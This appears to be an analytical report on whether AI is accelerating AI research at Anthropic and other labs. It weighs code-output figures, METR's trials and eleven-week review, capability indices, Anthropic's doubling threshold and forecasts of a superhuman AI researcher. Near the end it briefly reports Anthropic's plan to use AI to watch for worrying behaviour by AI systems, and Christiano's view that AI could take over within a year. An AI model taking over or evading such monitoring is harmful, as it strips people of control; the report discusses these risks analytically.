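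Anthropic also says that its engineers now merge eight times as much code as before. If Claude wrote exactly 80 per cent of it, the other 20 per cent would still be 1.6 times as much as engineers merged before. People are unlikely to type more code now than they did without AI, so the 80 per cent figure is probably too low. Anthropic acknowledges gaps in its records and says that the lines not credited to Claude include automatically generated code.

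Anthropic's introduction measures the eightfold increase against output from 2021 to 2025, while the main text measures it against 2024. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose in 2025, so the baseline affects the size of the increase. The main text also describes the output of "the typical engineer", but Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that the figure is an average, which a few very prolific people could raise. Anthropic itself says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

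In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated or led in more than 90 per cent of the work, and none reached AL5.

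Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. It is good evidence that Claude's role grew quickly, but much weaker evidence of how much faster research became. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and didn't affect the rest, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If it also doubled the speed of the rest, research would go 2.7 times as fast. If people spent all the time they saved on checking Claude's work, research would go no faster.

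The index is also hard to verify because Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk.

OpenAI announced the same month that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as an AI that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. The definition does not set a success rate or limit how much help the AI may need, and agents still needed help with most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed.

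By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000 worth. These figures measure effort rather than results, so an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

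OpenAI also ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any earlier month since records began in January 2025, but its computing power had grown significantly too. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to grow as fast as these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

Import AI considers Google DeepMind the most cautious of the three companies about automating research. But DeepMind does support automating alignment research "when feasible". Alignment research aims to make AI behave as people intend.

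### Trials with programmers

None of these company figures comes from comparing people who use AI with similar people who don't. METR has run two randomised trials to make that comparison. In the first, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced programmers listed tasks they planned to do on open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), so the programmers worked at about 0.84 times their speed without AI. They believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

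This is strong evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI helps them, but much weaker evidence about AI companies in late 2026, which have far better models. Kwa also attributes part of the mistake to the programmers' inexperience with AI, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff.

METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took 18 per cent less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the newcomers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

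METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they kept some tasks out of the trial. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

For example, suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI would cut the total from 65 hours to 47, making the work 1.4 times as fast. If the programmer left the tenth task out of the trial, the trial would show no effect.

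METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Participants who ran several agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR thinks AI probably sped up programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but regards the trial as only very weak evidence of how much more. Trials like this also become harder to run as AI improves, because the people and tasks that benefit most are the most likely to drop out.

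### What workers believe

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) and value (how much more useful work a person produces with AI). The median answer was 3x for speed but between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question.

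The answers differ partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might quickly build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, which is a large speedup on that task but may do little for the project.

Value is closer to what matters for AI progress, but even these lower estimates may be too high. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down experienced programmers in METR's trial. METR's employees, who know about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

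The sample may not be representative either. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and other participants came from its staff's professional networks.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. That wording should exclude some of the low-value extra work, but the median answer was still about 4 times, twice the top of METR's range. Anthropic's staff had a model that few outsiders could use, which may explain part of the gap. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), by October staff in informal polls put their speed-up as high as 12 times, which METR considered very weak evidence.

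### What eight times the code implies

Kwa tried to estimate uplift without asking anyone how productive they felt. He started from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code and assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. An uplift of 2, in his sense, means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast. With the Cobb-Douglas formula,

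uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

In both this calculation and the bottleneck example, coding took up half the original job and becomes eight times faster, but the uplift here is 2.8 instead of 1.8. The results differ because people use the time they save differently. In the bottleneck example, they keep the same mix of work, so code output rises only 1.8-fold, and even instant coding could only double it. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so its staff must now produce more code relative to their other work. Kwa assumes that they do this because the extra code is worth having.

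Nobody knows how easily extra code can substitute for other research work, such as planning experiments. Kwa found that this *elasticity of substitution* hardly affects the estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research.

| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
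| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding and put the time saved into that other work, so coding must have become enormously faster for output to rise eightfold. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a smaller gain in speed explains the same rise in output. These differences in coding time and speed almost cancel out when output rises about eightfold.

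AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. In one of his cases, routine code becomes about 23 times faster to write and important code only 2.8 times faster, which gives an uplift of 2.5, the same as his central estimate for Anthropic.

A more serious problem is that AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Claude writes 1.83 times as many lines as a person would, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

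Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the recent growth. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, then rose to 5.8 and 8 times that level in the next two quarters. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and newer models do not seem much wordier to Kwa.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush, commenting on a draft, suggested that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy as people and that about half the code might have very little value. The real increase would then be closer to 2.5-fold, and Kwa's basic formula would give an uplift of only 1.6. Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible for a single researcher, but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of one metric.

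Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by having AI delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code. It could also publish how much time its researchers now spend coding. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's basic figure would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

### Research beyond coding

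How much more AI can speed up AI research depends on whether it can take over the work that surrounds coding. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents tried to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of roughly $18,000.

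The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. So the experiment shows that agents can search for solutions very effectively once somebody has turned a research question into a score, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can choose a good question.

Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Claude saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher did. It preferred the proposals from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time, and those from Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 per cent of the time.

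The researcher had chosen badly in these cases. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was strong, the models' proposals won only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude could therefore be useful as a second opinion when a project is going wrong, but the results don't support letting it replace the researcher.

Import AI argues that AI may not need much originality to speed up progress, because ideas as important as the transformer are rare and most advances come from making a system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But agents trailed people in some tests of this kind of work. In one test, agents had to improve small language models through extra training. The best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent in spring 2026, compared with 51 per cent for versions that human researchers had trained.

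### From uplift to the progress multiplier

Speeding up researchers speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of research is proportional to uplift^0.55 when compute is held fixed. An uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of 3.5.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities, which improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. In Anthropic's example, the two normally contribute equally, so doubling overall progress through algorithms alone means tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement. If that pace is proportional to the speed of research, the uplift required is 3^(1/0.55), or about 7.4, whereas Kwa puts it at roughly 3.5.

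The table shows the same steps applied to the other estimates, assuming that researchers at AI companies gain as much as the people in METR's survey did.

| Uplift | Where the figure comes from | Speed of research | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Low end of METR's survey | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | High end of METR's survey | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff poll | 2.1 | 1.6 |
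| 7.4 | Needed to double progress | 3.0 | 2.0 |

These figures are rough because neither the exponent nor the equal split between compute and algorithms is well established. But they show how staff could honestly report a fourfold gain while the company's models improved much less than twice as fast. In April 2026, Anthropic attributed its acceleration mainly to "engineering execution rather than research judgment". In August, it still believed that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

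Research can speed up a lot even when the progress multiplier is below 2, because the multiplier leaves out the growth in compute that would have happened anyway. Kwa calculates that if compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast, with AI's help accounting for only a doubling.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. That is higher than any of the multipliers in the table from reported or inferred uplift. It also surprised forecasters. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The uplift figures date from the first half of the year, and AI's help may have grown a great deal by October. But 1.9 measures how much progress sped up for any reason, so it equals the progress multiplier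 only if AI caused all of the change and gave no help in the earlier period. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

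## Whether frontier models are improving faster

METR got its figure of 1.9 by comparing how fast Anthropic's scores on a capabilities index rose before and after October 2025. An index can show a real acceleration, but its slope also depends on which tests and models people include and where they divide the timeline.

### How an index turns test scores into a trend

No single benchmark works for long. Early models score close to zero on a hard test and later ones score close to 100 per cent on an easy one, so neither test shows how far apart they are. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this with a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

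expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here, *a* sets how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The table shows three imaginary models on two benchmarks with difficulties of 130 and 160, with *a* set to 0.1.

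| Ability of the model | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 165 | 97% | 62% |
| 180 | 99% | 88% |

Each model is 15 points better than the last, but the final improvement raises the score by only 2 percentage points on the easy benchmark, compared with 26 on the hard one. Without hard benchmarks, the best model's measured lead would depend on a few questions, some of which may be faulty.

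An index's mix of subjects can also create an apparent speed-up. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year in coding and in everything else. The company then shifts effort towards coding, which now gains 25 points a year while everything else gains 5. An index that weights the two equally still rises by about 15 points a year, but one that gives coding four fifths of the weight rises by about 21, or 1.4 times as fast as before.

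A single unusual model can also make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose progress is a steady 15 points a year, and an exceptionally large training run adds a one-off gain of 10 points. A new trend that starts just before that run would show a gain of 25 points in its first year, or 1.7 times the old rate. With no further jumps, the average would fall to 20 points a year after two years and 17.5 after four. A lasting acceleration would not fade like this, but after only one year it can look the same as a one-off gain.

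Random scatter in the scores always makes some date look like a turning point, so a break date is more convincing when analysts choose it for an independent reason than when they pick it after looking at the scores.

### The public trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well different curves predicted data that had not been used to fit them, because a curve with an extra bend will nearly always fit the data used to draw it but will predict new data better only if the bend is real. Three of the four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models drove it.

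According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The new rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch later estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. The table uses scores from the first analysis and from Epoch's page on *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's flagship model.

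| Period | Change in ECI score | Months | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1 (December 2024) | 125.8 to 142.3 | 21 | 9.4 |
| o1 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 142.3 to 150 | 8 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 150 to 167 | 13 | 15.7 |

The rates in the last column rise each time, but if GPT-5 had scored two points higher, the last two would be 14.6 and 13.8, and progress would seem to have slowed slightly. The average from o1 to GPT-6 Astra is about 14 points a year, in line with Epoch's trend.

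The public data therefore support one acceleration in 2024, followed by fast and fairly steady progress. They do not show the best available models improving twice as fast after October 2025. Epoch's increase of 90 per cent and METR's factor of 1.9 are the same size but describe different changes. METR compares Anthropic's recent pace with a period that began in March 2024, most of which falls after the acceleration Epoch found.

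### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models and sample tasks from those benchmarks. METR also saw records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents, along with surveys of how much AI helped each team. It interviewed about 15 important Anthropic staff and met frequently with the two researchers it believed knew the most about measuring AI's effect on Anthropic's research. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases where it considered the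 information too sensitive.

The full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings relied on the redacted material. According to the translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR was also free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

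The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. 80,000 Hours illustrates the earlier pace with two years of Claude's progress. In late 2023, Claude was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo. By late 2025, according to Anthropic, Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an app similar to Slack.

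Three unreleased models are important to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that they finished training between July and October 2026. The public models alone could suggest one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise little change in pace. According to thezvi, the newest internal models make that reading untenable and raise an earlier estimate of about 1.7, from an Anthropic system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), to about 1.9. A lasting acceleration predicts high scores like these after the jump, but three models from the same few months cover only a short period.

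Based on everything it had seen, including the redacted material, METR also judged that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it allows for a misleading set of benchmarks or an unusual starting period, as well as the statistical uncertainty in the trend.

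METR's staff had not expected a clear acceleration. They thought that because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute, other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to make up for both. Most people who worked on the project now accept the figure of about two, but some disagreement remains.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Anthropic's compute had been growing all along, and steady growth doesn't make the trend steeper.

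A hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but according to 80,000 Hours, none of these can explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, the gain is 0.9. AI's share of that is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. The other causes add 0.18, so without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.18 times the old pace. The progress multiplier is the current pace divided by the pace without AI, 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6.

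| Total speed-up | Basis | Speed-up from AI's help alone | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's judgement | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | AECI scores | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 2 | METR's overall judgement | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 | High end of METR's judgement | 2.6 | 2.1 |

All four rows are based on the assumptions that the 80 per cent figure is right and that AI gave negligible help in the earlier period. If AI was already helping a little in 2025, the true multiplier is somewhat higher.

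Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. The public part includes interviews in which researchers said AI was greatly speeding up work in their areas. One said promising directions had emerged because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. METR heard that AI mainly helped people do research rather than doing it on its own, but METR saw early signs that independent contributions would soon matter more.

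80,000 Hours adds that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. But METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and Anthropic was fairly confident that such causes produced the 2025 speed-up. If something other than AI started the acceleration, its timing is weak evidence that AI contributed. The case that AI contributed depends more on why the fast pace continued through 2026, which is largely what the redacted evidence concerns.

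In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model reported a 12-fold uplift, about double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt under which a 12-fold uplift would give a progress multiplier of about 2.5, if compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress. A multiplier of 1.6 to 1.7 would need an uplift of only four- to fivefold.

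The gap could exist even if the staff did not exaggerate. People with access to the newest model may not be typical, and their gains from it can improve only later models, because its own training has finished. If their estimates are roughly right, Anthropic's next generations should improve faster still. METR also saw indications that some growth rates had recently risen again.

METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Even without a bottleneck, the feedback might not be self-sustaining, since progress could stay at twice the old pace.

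### What could make the estimate wrong

Ord reads the benchmark scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off improvement. After allowing for this, he finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before, which is below METR's confidence interval but within the range of its overall judgement. If AI still accounted for 80 per cent of the speed-up, the progress multiplier would be 1.3.

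Todd had raised a similar possibility after Claude Mythos Preview appeared. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times as large. A company that makes such a leap gets some of its future gains early and can't keep increasing size at that rate. Todd also thought the result might be a fluke, or might reflect Anthropic catching up after lagging on the ECI.

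He proposed checking the jump against the model's 80 per cent time horizon, which should be around six hours if the jump was as large as the benchmarks suggested. Naam later put it at about four hours. The shortfall is a little over half a doubling, well within the errors in such measurements, so it is only slight evidence that the index exaggerated the jump.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the benchmark scores are not the main reason for METR's conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic didn't redact. METR confirms that the redacted evidence made it give more weight to the figure of about two. This is a reasonable defence, but outsiders can criticise only the weaker part of the case and must trust METR about the rest.

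METR repeated the public part of the analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models, and almost every version still showed progress at around twice the old rate. These checks make it unlikely that one unusual benchmark produced the result, but they can't correct a problem that affects every version, such as the AECI's reliance on tasks that are easy to grade.

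Well-specified tasks are also the ones on which companies can most easily train models, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. But METR notes that AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Scores on mathematics benchmarks, for instance, have not begun rising much faster, even though AI has begun to tackle famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

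The earlier period is another weak point, because METR acknowledges reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the industry's best models were gaining 15 points a year in that period and Anthropic's only 11, a 1.9-fold speed-up would bring Anthropic to about 21 points a year, or 1.4 times the industry's earlier pace. The speed-up would be real, but much of it would be Anthropic catching up to a normal rate.

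### Why the public trend shows no doubling

Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less closely tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models. Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

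The two trends can both be accurate because they measure different things. Epoch's frontier is the best score from any company, so it can miss an acceleration at a company that isn't in the lead. Suppose the leader starts at 150 and gains 15 points a year, while a rival starts at 140 and gains 28. The rival takes about nine months to catch up, and until then the frontier still rises at 15 points a year. Epoch also can't score models that a company hasn't released, and METR's estimate depends partly on three such models.

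The coming year should help distinguish between two explanations for Anthropic's faster pace. If Anthropic was only catching up, its pace should fall back towards the industry's once it has done so. If AI's help is the main cause, the faster pace should continue, and rivals with equally good agents should speed up too. The best publicly available models should also improve faster once Anthropic releases its internal models or their successors. OpenAI had so far found only a small increase in its own rate of progress in internal research, so the evidence for a doubling comes from one company.

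The step in 2024 and the change in October 2025 are also not the repeated acceleration that an intelligence explosion would produce. Reasoning models caused the 2024 step across the industry, before AI gave researchers much help. The October 2025 change has been measured only at Anthropic, and even there AI was probably not the main cause at the start.

Anthropic's earlier documents also fit METR's result better than they first appear to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, described the model's ability to speed up the company's research as "in line with current trends". This description is compatible with an acceleration, because the trend could already have been much faster than before. Anthropic also judged the model to be well below the ability of its human researchers and engineers, and METR's outside tests were consistent with this.

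| Date in 2026 | Source | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report, public version | Speed-up of less than 2 |
| August | METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 |
| 1 September | System card for Claude Mythos 5.1 | Effect on research "in line with current trends" |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| 5 November | METR, AECI scores only | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
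| 5 November | METR, overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The figures in the table are all consistent with a speed-up between 1.5 and 2, but none is precise enough to show whether the true value is above or below 2. Anthropic's "less than 2" is technically compatible with METR's 1.97, though METR thought the public wording understated the acceleration.

### Anthropic's reply and its threshold

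McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, defended the redactions. According to ETV Bharat, he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. He noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models, and that by default the pace could increase further. He promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood against its policy.

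In the May review that criticised Anthropic's staff survey, METR (2026) also found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other objections, METR said Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research.

By November, the dispute was over whether such an acceleration had reached Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress. In a separate review of the August risk report, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. After reading METR's later assessment, Cotra, who works there, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

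People can draw different conclusions from the same estimate partly because they compare it with different baselines. A pace of 1.9 is almost double the old one. But the policy also requires twice the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If other causes would have raised the pace to 1.18 anyway, the threshold is about 2.4. If AI always accounts for 80 per cent of the gain, the baseline rises with the total speed-up, which then has to reach about 2.7 to be double the baseline. METR's central estimate is below 2.7, although its confidence interval includes that figure.

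On 2 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but its 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 concluded that the model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accused the company of gaslighting its readers about this risk.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors it had decided, based partly on forecasts, that the threshold was met. The system card concerned one model and the filing concerned the company's direction, so both statements can be true. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how large an acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders cannot judge the forecast.

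The same amendment proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share for Anthropic's stock market listing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The company's motives don't show whether the forecast is right. A company seeking investors has reason to present its progress as fast, but it also risks lawsuits if it hides a danger it knows about.

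Anthropic was still assessing the data and the implications of its decision. Its policy for this stage includes recording critical AI development work and using AI to search those records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on the company's news or policy pages.

OpenAI reportedly rated a model High for self-improvement in November, but this has not been confirmed. Even if it did, a model can receive that rating without OpenAI's models improving any faster.

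## Who says it has begun, who says it is near, and who doubts it

After METR's November report, several forecasters predicted an intelligence explosion much sooner than they had before, while others still saw little reason to expect one. They disagree partly about what counts as an intelligence explosion. People who say it has begun usually mean that AI is helping to build better AI, while those who say it is near mean that AI will soon take over AI research. Many doubters accept some of this but don't expect progress to keep accelerating.

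### Self-improvement in the broad sense

Dario Amodei wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement (RSI) "is starting to happen across the industry". The following month, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI ...", with researchers and models working together on the next models, according to The Random Archivist's *2027*, a personal blog. Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already helping the company train and release models faster. He expected more acceleration over the next twelve months.

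All three men were describing a loop in which people still direct the work, and few informed people deny that it exists. Even Naam, a sceptic, thinks AI makes researchers more productive and that strong models can train and improve smaller ones, but he has seen no convincing evidence of more autonomous kinds of self-improvement.

Executives stand to gain from making such claims, especially on a call with investors. Amodei used his claim to argue that the industry should slow down, which is harder to explain as salesmanship, although warning that a product is powerful can also advertise it.

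### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues made the boldest detailed forecast. They predict that a superhuman AI researcher, better than the best people at all AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone substantially and deliberately slows the work. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent.

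They changed their minds mainly because METR's figures imply that AI's help alone has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They then estimated the date in several ways. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
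|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of a software explosion by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
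| Keep only the runs of their full model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The simplest extrapolations are the most persuasive because they don't depend on automation speeding up progress any further. If the recent pace continued, the research-taste method would still give a date in 2027. Davidson's model can't show that an explosion will happen, because that is its starting assumption.

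The February date deserves the least weight. Under the model used, the event had less than a 4 per cent chance, yet it seems to have happened, so the model may be wrong. Keeping only the few runs that match doesn't fix that. The date also depends on treating METR's estimate as exact, although at the low end of METR's range AI's help alone would have sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues got later dates when they also required the model to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. They published quickly, warned of possible errors in the modelling and could not say with confidence why their model had failed.

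They also want the industry to pause, partly because they think companies are not on track to make such an AI share human aims. They are therefore forecasting something they hope to prevent, and a pause would make the forecast impossible to check.

### Others who expect it soon

Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon, thezvi reports. He thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he has also called for a pause. A takeover concerns who has power, so it is a different milestone from automated research. If it happened that soon and world output then doubled within a year, there would have been no four-year doubling first, which makes it a fast takeoff by his own test. He once gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

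Ajeya Cotra claims that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration. That threshold is only a doubling of the pace of progress, much less than the speedup needed to fit years of progress into months.

Benjamin Todd changed his position during the year. After Claude Mythos Preview appeared, he thought it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had started. In November, according to thezvi, he extrapolated Anthropic's figures on who leads its research and found that Claude would lead most of it by mid-2027 and might be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. His calculation is nearly the same as one of Lifland and colleagues' methods and uses the same data, so their agreement is little additional evidence.

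Zvi Mowshowitz, who is somewhat more cautious, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, though not far below, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. He thinks those who changed their forecasts dramatically should have done so months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already said much the same about their own progress.

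### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues argue, more conditionally, that AI may soon automate most AI research, that this could compress years of progress into months, and that governments should prepare before anyone knows whether this will happen. The paper's 22 authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

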